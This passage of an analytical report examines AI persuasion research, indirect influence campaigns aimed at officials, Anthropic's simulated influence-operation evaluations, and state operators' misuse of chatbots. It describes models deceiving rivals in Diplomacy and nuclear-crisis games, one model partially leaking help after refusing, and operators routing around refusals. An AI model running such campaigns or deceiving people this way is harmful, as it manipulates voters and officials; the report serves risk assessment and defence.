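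Most of the gains were associated with a rise in the number of checkable claims a model made. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Accuracy often fell, however. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o dropped from 78% to 62% when instructed to use facts. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a Llama model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. A campaign built on a real grievance could do without false claims.

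### Candidates and newer models

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and had each of them talk to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Waldron reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, but a co-author, Gabriela Czarnek, told Science in Poland that the figure was 2.3.

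The same method moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that effects also reached double figures on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans probably had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics, and a planner would prefer a surface issue on which people are still undecided. In these experiments too, the chatbots were far less persuasive without facts. In all three countries, they made more false claims when they argued for candidates on the right.

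In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the basic result with newer models, testing seven of them on 19,145 people. In one test, a chat raised the share who supported cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructing the models to use facts, with wording copied exactly from the British experiments, did not make them more persuasive overall. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

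A contest with experts gives the best idea of where AI's persuasive advantage comes from. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

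When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Much of a covert campaign consists of short comments under posts, where an AI can't use most of its advantage in making more claims, though it can still write far more comments than a person could.

### How long the effects last

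In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect on participants remained a month after the conversation. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained after a similar interval. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

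Some of the effect lasted, which suggests that participants had not just been telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But a permit can take a year, and if an operator persuaded residents at the start, little of the effect would remain by the time of the vote. The operator could reach the same people again, but that would cost more and give them another chance to notice the campaign.

### Why studies of personalisation disagree

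There is limited evidence that AI can find the argument that works on each individual, though many people worry that it will. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known positive result. In its experiment, 900 people each argued an assigned side in a ten-minute debate against another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent's side were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the information than without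 it.

In the British experiments, by contrast, personal information added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about 5%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. The 81% figure combines the benefits of using GPT-4 and of knowing about the participant. Without personal facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, so the facts alone raised them by about 49% (1.81 divided by 1.22). That estimate is based on 150 debates of each kind and is barely statistically significant. Small experiments with barely significant results tend to overstate the effect, and the British estimate comes from a far larger sample.

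Lin and colleagues' work shows how much a proper control group matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that every chat in their first three experiments was tailored, and that a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. But this may be because people who tell a chatbot more about themselves are easier to persuade. A fourth experiment included people who got untailored answers, and *Personalized to Persuade* counts personalisation as ineffective in that experiment.

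Comparing a well-matched message with a badly matched one also inflates the apparent benefit of tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants were willing to give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician whose message matched their ideology, for each standard deviation in how liberal they were. The study compared liberal messages with conservative ones and included no neutral message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) did include generic appeals for donations. Correctly tailored appeals beat them in one of two studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong type of person did worse in both. A foreign operator with a poor understanding of its audience might therefore do better with generic messages.

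The amount of personal data doesn't explain the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues' GPT-4 had six demographic facts, while the British models had each person's starting opinion and written reasons, and some had nine further details. If more data made tailoring work better, the British effect should have been larger. The kind of data may matter instead. *Personalized to Persuade* points to an argument that tailoring has to use personality or moral values.

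Format could also matter. People reveal their concerns in a conversation, so a chatbot can adapt to them without a profile. A chatbot that makes 20 claims is also likely to include one that suits the listener. Salvi and colleagues allowed GPT-4 only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which made choosing the right argument more important. If so, personal data should help most with short single messages, but those results conflict too. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) lists cases where messages matched to personality or values beat generic ones, and large studies that found little gain over a strong generic prompt.

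Tailoring the wording probably makes an already good message slightly more persuasive. Choosing whom to address is a separate decision, and these experiments provide little evidence about its value because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random.

### From agreeing to acting

People may not act on the opinions they report on a rating scale. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their own names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

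The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, there was almost no correlation between the two effects (0.05). Giving facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions. It was the least effective of eight for getting signatures, raising signing by 16 points, compared with 24 points for a mixture of all the strategies.

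Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. This suits an indirect campaign, whose operators look for people who already have a grievance. In the invented county with 200 residents furious about well water, an operator would probably gain more by getting those 200 to a hearing than by persuading the other thousand. But attending a hearing takes much more time than signing a petition, so the petition results may overstate how many would come.

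### Persuasion that people didn't ask for

In all these studies, people had agreed to take part in the conversation, usually for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to discuss the topic. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot began arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted the conversation.

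Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, with users whose chatbot had never raised the subject, moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 point, compared with about 21 points for the open conversation.

One reason for the gap was low exposure. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. But even among users the covert message reached, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations. The passages that named the policy had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

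Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The researchers had told the chatbot to be restrained, so a more aggressive version might persuade more people, but more users would notice the attempt.

An operator with fake accounts would usually have worse access than the researchers, who controlled a tool that people were using every week. If an operator got 5% of a county's adults into a full conversation, and each conversation worked as well as the open one did, opinion across the county would move by about 1 point (5% of 21). But hiding that the speaker is an AI might not weaken the arguments. Waldron describes a study in which AI arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they came from a human expert.

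### Whether a change on one issue spreads to another

Nearly all of these experiments measure opinion on the subject under discussion, but an indirect campaign has to affect a decision about something else. The simplest way this could happen would be if residents who got angrier about their power bills also turned against the factory. Political scientists call this spread of opinion change from one issue to another "dynamic constraint", and the evidence for it is poor.

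*Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) reports survey experiments with members of the public and political elites. Even when participants held opinions that normally go together, as support for higher taxes and support for welfare might, changing one opinion need not change the related ones. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)* lists nine misstatements in the article but leaves that conclusion in place, since the average effect on the other opinions is small and indistinguishable from zero.

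Telling people that two issues are linked doesn't seem to make a change in belief about one spread to the other. In *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, an experiment with 2,414 Americans used facts about either income inequality or social mobility. Some participants also read a cue saying that the two issues are linked. The facts strongly affected beliefs about the issue they covered but had no effect on beliefs about the other, with or without the cue. The author had expected the cue to work, and in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* calls the idea that it would "the beautiful lie".

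Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt are more hopeful in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. They mapped how Americans' attitudes are connected and used the map to predict which ones would change together, in two experiments with about 3,000 people each. If such predictions hold up, a planner could use them to look for the few pairs of issues where changing one attitude also changes the other. The example of the factory and the power bills would work only if those two issues were such a pair.

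Testing an indirect campaign on simulated people could badly mislead a planner. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), researchers strengthened one belief in AI agents, and a related belief also grew stronger while an unimportant one stayed fairly stable. The experiment used a different kind of persuasion from the surveys, so their results are only loosely comparable. But if simulated people's beliefs are more tightly connected than real people's, these tests will make indirect campaigns look more effective than they are.

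An indirect campaign can also work without this kind of spread if the board postpones the factory just because angry residents keep calling about their bills. Then the campaign has to change either the board's perception of what residents want or the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to people compared with everything else. Salience can rise while opinions stay the same, as when a resident who has always thought bills were too high starts to care enough to write to the board.

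The spillover results leave this route possible, but the persuasion experiments don't show that it works. They measured agreement, signatures and donations, but not whether an official saw the signatures and acted differently on another matter. Coppock and Green's work with elites doesn't show whether it works either, because officials can vote against their own opinions for fear of voters.

### An experiment on indirect persuasion

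A direct test would need both decision-makers and people who might pressure them. Researchers could recruit groups of 25 consenting adults to play the residents and planning board of a fictional county. The 20 residents would use an online forum and talk to a chatbot for several weeks. The five board members, ideally former local officials, would read the forum and residents' letters, hear evidence about a proposed factory, and vote on whether to postpone it. Because each board makes only one decision, the researchers would randomly assign whole counties to experimental conditions.

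| What residents discuss with the chatbot | Purpose |
|---|---|
| An unrelated, harmless subject | Shows how often boards postpone anyway |
| Reasons to oppose the factory | Measures ordinary, direct persuasion |
| A grievance chosen by experienced human campaigners, with no mention of the factory | Shows whether indirect persuasion works |
| A grievance chosen by an AI planning tool, with no mention of the factory | Measures what AI planning adds |

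The human campaigners and the planning tool would get the same information about the county and the same amount of time. One language model would conduct all the conversations, so that better writing couldn't be mistaken for better planning. In half of the counties, the campaigns should aim for approval instead of delay. Otherwise, a grievance that makes boards cautious about everything would look like successful steering.

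The main outcome would be the board's vote. The researchers would also measure how residents feel about the grievance, how important they think it is, how many write letters, and what the board believes residents want. Comparing that belief with a survey of the residents would show whether the campaign had changed public opinion or only the board's perception of it. If the vote didn't change, these measurements would show where the campaign had failed.

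Such an experiment would be large but possible. If boards postpone half the time without any campaign, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% requires about 170 counties in each of the four conditions. That is 17,000 people in total, fewer than Chen, Kalla and Le recruited, although each would have to stay for weeks. Detecting uplift would be much harder. If human planning raised the rate to 65% and AI planning raised it to 70%, detecting the difference would require nearly 1,400 counties, or about 35,000 people, per condition.

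Participants would have to know beforehand that someone might try to influence them, and get a full explanation afterwards. The warning could make them more suspicious than real residents. Participants playing board members also don't have to face their neighbours or win the next election, so they might give in to angry letters, or ignore them, more easily than a real board would. Researchers could check this by showing serving officials the same letters and asking how they would vote.

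## Tests of AI systems that plan and run campaigns

Developers who test whether AI can run a whole influence campaign mostly use simulated people, which is cheaper than recruiting large numbers of volunteers and harms nobody. The developers give a model an aim and imitation social media tools, then score how much of the campaign it completes.

### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

Anthropic introduced such a test in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release generally. The model's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with it, describes two scenarios in which simulated moderators and opponents obstruct the model. In one, a user asks the model to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate through a fake grassroots campaign. In the other, the model must find and inflame a country's demographic divisions.

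Anthropic ran both scenarios on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. The scores therefore measure what a model could do if it did not refuse. Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and a model's score was the average share of them that it met.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with a revised method. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, uses the same method. The test calls for a campaign lasting several weeks and interrupts it with account bans and posting limits. Its three difficulty levels differ in the number of false personas, the platforms and the campaign's length. Each model tries each scenario eight times per level, and the published score, out of 32, is its median at the hardest level.

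| Model, helpful-only version | Suppressing votes | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| **April 2026, share of 70 criteria** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| **September 2026, points out of 32** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

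The April and September scores come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. But Anthropic's written judgments changed a good deal in those five months. In April it said that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage a network of personas effectively by itself, and outside evaluators' results were consistent with this. In September it said that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 had "operational capability in running influence campaigns".

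Mythos 5.1 also scored at least five points higher than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, under the same method. Its score is so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish it from a better model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on 9 November, so a better model may already exist.

A score of 29.5 out of 32, or about 92%, is what Anthropic calls a "campaign execution score". A model can earn most of the points by running a campaign competently, even if the campaign changes nobody's vote, so the score doesn't mean that the campaign would have a 92% chance of working.

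The two scenarios also leave out what makes a campaign indirect. The vote-suppression campaign is about the candidate it is meant to harm. The polarisation campaign resembles the Internet Research Agency's work, which often wasn't aimed at a particular decision. Finding a country's divisions is part of choosing a surface issue, but a planner who wants to delay a factory also has to know which of those divisions would make a county board postpone a permit. Neither scenario includes such a decision-making body.

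### When a score becomes a warning

Anthropic has two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over a long period without the target noticing.

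Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classed the result as inconclusive because scores were close to the test's maximum and Claude had played the people the campaign targeted. Only tests with human participants can show whether people come to trust a persona or still hold a new belief a month later.

That reasoning is sound, but it means the existing test can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold. Because the audience is simulated, a high score is inconclusive, however high it is. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's biological thresholds, asking what higher number would have triggered the next threshold.

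The tiers also mainly measure how much the model does alone, which matters most to an operator with no staff. Suppose a state agency has twenty employees who write the posts and run the accounts, and it uses AI only for planning, to decide which grievance to exploit. The AI would have automated few of the infrastructure steps, so it could fall short of both tiers even if its advice decided whether the campaign succeeded.

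Measuring uplift would require human teams to run the simulated campaign with and without the model. Anthropic's April system card includes similar "uplift trials" in biology. The published influence results compare models only with other models, so they don't show whether 29.5 points is better or worse than a competent public relations firm would achieve.

### With safeguards in place

The fully trained models hardly took part. Mythos Preview completed almost none of the tasks because it generally refused at the outset, and Anthropic reports that the trained versions of its September models refused too. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company gives the same result for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, those were the only two models to complete more than half of the tasks. (Opus 4.6 passed half in one scenario, so this presumably refers to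 the average of both, which was 51% for Mythos Preview and 44% for Opus 4.6.)

In a separate test, Anthropic simulates conversations in which a bad actor works towards an influence operation step by step, which makes the test harder to pass by refusing at once. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of these conversations and Opus 4.7 in 94%. That difference may be chance, since Anthropic reported margins of error of around five points for a later set of election conversations. Mythos 5.1 scored 90% on that later set.

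Some of the failures are partial. In one election test, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of invented supporters. Mythos 5.1 declined each time but also described how such a list could be put together, which Anthropic judged could help the user. Anthropic's audit also found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

The near-total refusals probably overstate how well training protects against an indirect campaign. In both autonomous scenarios, the stated purpose plainly breaks Anthropic's rules. But much of the work in an indirect campaign looks like ordinary local politics, which a model should help with. Anthropic's 600 election prompts include 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material, and Mythos 5.1 refused none of them. A resident angry about power bills and an operator posing as one may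 ask for the same leaflet, and the model can't tell them apart by that request. The protection therefore has to come from monitoring accounts and payments over time, which these tests don't measure.

Refusals also matter only if the operator depends on a model that refuses. Real operators have worked around refusals or switched to other tools.

### Manipulation in other risk frameworks

Developers disagree about whether manipulation is one of the most severe risks of AI. OpenAI's policy for tracking severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, originally included persuasion. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written persuasion slightly above the threshold for medium risk. It removed the category in April 2025 and has since relied on usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse.

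OpenAI's choice has some merit. The harm from an influence campaign depends far more on distribution and audience than the harm from a pathogen's recipe does, so a test of the model alone predicts less. But rules and investigations work only on OpenAI's own services and usually only after an operation has begun, while a test before release can at least give warning.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, describes later studies with about 10,000 participants in the United States, Britain and India, on public policy, finance and health. How often the model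 used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Scores that count a campaign's actions may therefore be poor measures of its effect.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that studies how AI influences people, and its researchers took part in the large British persuasion experiments of 2025. Those experiments provide evidence about conversations with real people, which Anthropic's simulation lacks, but they don't include a many-step campaign as the simulation does. Combining the two would be a sensible next step.

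European rules have narrowed the gap between the companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories with the most capable models must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it. The code's description of this risk includes attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so it could cover a campaign aimed at five county commissioners if their vote were considered high-stakes.

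### Reasoning about an opponent

Predicting and changing what another party will do is harder than running a campaign's accounts, which is clerical work. Researchers have studied this harder task in games for longer than they have studied social media.

The best-known early case is Cicero, which Meta's researchers described in *Science* in 2022. Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe. Players negotiate in private before each turn and then all move at once, so a player can promise support and attack instead. Cicero predicted each player's next move from the board and its conversations, planned a move that would do well against those predictions, and wrote messages to fit the plan. In Lefebvre's terms, it kept a separate Tyx for every rival and revised it each turn.

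Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, where it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had people play about two dozen more games with Cicero and found that it won through better strategy but was still worse than people at deception and persuasion.

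Current models are much better persuaders than Cicero, as the contest with elite debaters showed. But Diplomacy is still a poor test of planning a campaign in a real county, because the game has fixed rules, everyone can see all the pieces, and each move has a result within minutes. Cicero also had many thousands of past games to learn from. A planner trying to delay a factory may see one vote a year, by a county board that has never considered a factory before.

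In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, the models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose an announcement and an action, which could differ.

The models used that freedom without being told to. They signalled one action while planning another, and their written reasoning included assessments of what the opponent believed about them. This is reflexive control in its original military sense, and the models were general-purpose ones with no special training for it.

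In the simulated crises, threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and nearly all the games involved some use of nuclear weapons. A model can write a persuasive account of its opponent's thinking and still choose a threat that makes the opponent fight harder. The opponents were also language models, so they may have been easy to understand because they reasoned alike, or they may have been more aggressive than any cabinet would be. The games show that models try to reason about an opponent's thinking, but provide little evidence of how accurately they would predict a human official.

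### Swarms of agents

One planner can direct many AI agents. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* in *Science*. They defined a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write and adapting to how people respond. They warned that swarms could make a fringe view look common, because people judge what their neighbours think partly by what they see those neighbours say.

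That mechanism matters for indirect campaigns, which may need to change only what officials think voters want. But the article is a policy essay, best read as a forecast by well-informed people. It extrapolates from separate abilities, such as persuasive writing and coordination between agents, to what a combined system might do. It doesn't report a swarm that changed an election or a decision.

Researchers have tested parts of the forecast in simulations. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that placed a group of AI operators among ordinary users. Operators that only knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as closely as operators that discussed and voted on their plans. Coordination took the Social Design Agency many meetings, but it may take software little effort. As the operators became better organised,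 their messages became more alike and their timing more synchronised, which are both signs that investigators look for.

*IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) presents a simulator that runs whole campaigns on an imitation platform. It records what each actor was trying to do, who was exposed to each action, and what changed in the simulated population afterwards. It has worked with up to 100,000 agents.

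The main result is that the software can carry out a campaign's timeline at that size and leave a record that others can inspect. The beliefs that changed were variables that the researchers had configured, and each run had its own rules for measuring them. If a researcher makes simulated people respond more strongly to what they see, the same campaign will look more persuasive, so the simulator can't supply the missing figure for how strongly real people respond. It is useful for comparing defences under fixed assumptions and for testing detection methods on a campaign whose every participant is known.

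### Why good steps can make a poor campaign

An agent that handles each task well can still fail at a long campaign, because the chances of success at each step multiply. If a campaign has five steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole campaign succeeds about 3% of the time. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the campaign succeeds about 17% of the time. A moderate improvement at every step therefore makes the campaign more than five times as likely to succeed, which is the best argument for expecting AI planning to make a large difference.

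But AI may not improve every step. The table keeps distribution separate from the other four.

| Chance that distribution succeeds | Chance for each of the other four steps | Chance for the whole campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 90% | 3% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 90% | 33% |

If distribution stays at a 5% chance of success, raising each of the other four steps from 50% to 90% raises the whole campaign's chance from 0.3% to about 3%. Even a perfect planner could not raise it above 5%. These percentages are invented, but whatever the numbers, a campaign can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest step.

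An AI planner might improve a campaign's odds by retrying steps that fail. If each step has a 50% chance of success, one retry raises that to 75%, and a plan that needs five such steps to succeed works 24% of the time instead of 3%. But the planner has to know that a step failed. Anthropic's simulated environment includes a tool for tracking a campaign's metrics, so a model there can see when a post has done poorly. A county board doesn't publish a running measure of its concern, so a planner trying to worry the board would find it harder to tell whether a step had worked.

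A sponsor could also run more campaigns. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of success, have about a 6% chance of producing at least one success. At 3% each, the chance is about 46%. Cheap, mediocre campaigns could therefore be worth running for a state that would be happy to delay any of twenty factories. They are much less useful to a state that cares about one particular factory, because repeated attempts would target the same five commissioners, who would remember the previous one, so the attempts wouldn't be independent.

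Running more campaigns also raises the sponsor's risk of exposure. If investigators have a 10% chance of tracing each campaign to its sponsor, they have an 88% chance of tracing at least one of the twenty. If the campaigns share accounts or habits, one discovery could expose the rest.

### From simulated audiences to real ones

Anthropic explains that its result is inconclusive because strong performance against simulated targets "does not necessarily translate to real-world persuasive effect". One reason to expect a gap is that one Claude model writes the posts and Claude also plays the people reading them. The writer and the audience learned from much the same material, so arguments that seem convincing to one may seem convincing to the other. Another is that even Park and colleagues' best digital twins, built on real people's words, greatly exaggerated the effects of experiments.

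In a simulation, software also decides what each person sees, whereas real people have to choose to look. Even in Velez and colleagues' study, where people used the chatbot that covertly tried to persuade them every week, many never saw the policy mentioned. An operator with new accounts and no followers would have more trouble getting a message seen.

In a simulation, a ban removes an account and the model adapts, but a real platform's investigators may watch a network for months without acting, share what they learn with other companies, and then remove the whole network at once. Local opponents can also do things no test includes, such as knocking on a supposed neighbour's door and finding that nobody of that name lives there.

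*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) makes the same distinction: generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but it is still an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. The simulated tests provide evidence mostly about quantity and quality.

Simulations can also understate an AI's ability to mislead people, because models lean towards accurate information, which makes some simulated people harder to mislead than real ones. Anthropic also tests a model working alone with a fixed set of tools, whereas a state can add people who speak the dialect, know the commissioners and own a radio station. Those people may be able to fix the step at which the model fails. None of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved influence work with a Fable or Mythos model, so there is little or no public evidence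 of how the highest-scoring models perform with real operators.

Researchers could test the least-studied skill without deceiving anyone. They could collect a few hundred local permit disputes that boards settled after a model's training data ended, which for Mythos 5.1 was June 2026. The model would read the news coverage and minutes from before each vote, forecast the decision, and estimate how its forecast would change if a particular grievance had grown or faded. Researchers could check the forecasts of decisions against the votes and compare them with predictions from reporters who cover those boards. The estimates about grievances are harder to check because each board votes only once, but comparing disputes in similar counties where the grievance did and didn't grow would give a rough answer. If the model didn't predict votes better than the reporters, there would be little reason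 to trust its estimates about grievances.

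## State operators who used AI to plan

The operators described in AI companies' threat reports wanted help with choosing a strategy, modelling an audience, organising the work and writing content. Help with strategy or audiences could make a campaign better targeted, while help with organisation or writing mostly makes it cheaper or larger.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. Takaichi became Japan's first female prime minister soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement and describes a plan with six elements.

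| Element | What the user proposed | In the later status report? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative comments | Post and amplify criticism of Takaichi | Yes |
| Immigration | Criticise Takaichi's stance on immigrants, and send politicians complaints from fake foreign residents | Yes |
| Cost of living | Use fake accounts and local internet users to create pressure online | Yes |
| Far-right links | Accuse Takaichi of far-right leanings | Yes |
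| US tariffs | Stir up anger at America, to distract from relations with China | Yes |
| Inner Mongolia | Spread positive comments about conditions there | No |

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped asking. At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The status report omitted the only element that pointed to the remark behind the campaign. Outsiders don't know whether the planners dropped it on purpose. Without it, a Japanese reader would see complaints about prices, tariffs and extremism, but nothing about China's human rights record. The campaign was still only partly indirect, because it attacked Takaichi by name. It also aimed to damage a critic rather than to influence a particular decision.

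The status report listed the campaign's hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found small numbers of posts from late October on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a site for sharing artwork. Some of the posted memes accused Takaichi of meeting a Japanese nationalist leader. Another, with a Chinese title, complained that American beef had swallowed half of Japan's market. In November, accounts posting the same memes switched to a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag.

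Almost nobody saw the campaign's posts. One YouTube channel posted the same video three times, and by 28 November none of its videos had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the posts on X typically had no likes, replies or shares. Investigators probably missed part of the campaign, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

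The user's request already contained the six elements, so ChatGPT didn't choose the surface issues, though another AI system might have. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* says the group probably prepared the campaign with a different model, and the user's other reports mention experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. There is little evidence that AI helped carry out the campaign, although four of the five cartoons on one Pixiv account were labeled as AI-made.

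This case is the nearest thing on record to a test of what a refusal achieves. The operators launched the campaign about two weeks later with nearly the same topics, so the refusal did little to hinder them. It's much harder to say how much ChatGPT's help would have improved the campaign. A current model would have caught the unnatural hashtag and the Chinese title. A good planner might also have questioned the immigration element, because complaints from foreign residents could easily help a politician whose supporters want stricter rules. However, this advice would not have gained the accounts any followers.

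### Who chose the surface issue

In the table below, "none reported" means the company describes no such use of its model. "A person" means the issue was apparently in the user's instructions, though the user could have got the idea from another model first.

| Case | Choosing the strategy | Modelling the audience | Organising the work | Writing content | Who chose the surface issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
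| Takaichi, China | Refused | None reported | Edited status reports | None found from ChatGPT | A person |
| Data centres, China | None reported | None reported | Work reports, code for handling accounts | Comments, comic strips, edited images | A person |
| Tariffs, China | None reported | General advice on storing data | Edited work reports | Comments and cartoons | A person |
| Rybar, Russia | Edited and translated proposals | Questions about African elections | Translated a list of services | Posts, comments, videos | Apparently a person |
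| Iranian institutions | Drafted doctrine and campaign plans | Target databases | Manuals, schedules, ministry plans | Material in six languages | Institutions set the mission; unclear for single themes |
| Malaysian platform | None reported | Constituency profiles | Software to run accounts | Rewritten news, false dossiers | Apparently a person |
| UAE operation | Applied an existing doctrine | Files on politicians and journalists | Five lines of work at once | Testimony, reports, briefings | A person, in the doctrine file |

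The data centre campaign, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", shows that operators can use AI while leaving it few decisions. OpenAI thinks the operators belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They took a regional American newspaper's report about a grid operator's capacity auction, which sets what power stations earn for being available at times of peak demand. Then they asked ChatGPT for comic strips and short comments that blamed data centres and AI for the rising price and said ordinary households would pay it. Fake accounts posted the comics and comments on X next to links to real news stories.

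The grievance came from a newspaper article that a person had picked, and ChatGPT supplied the English text and the drawings. The operators also used hashtags such as #datacentersuccess, even though the posts complained about data centres.

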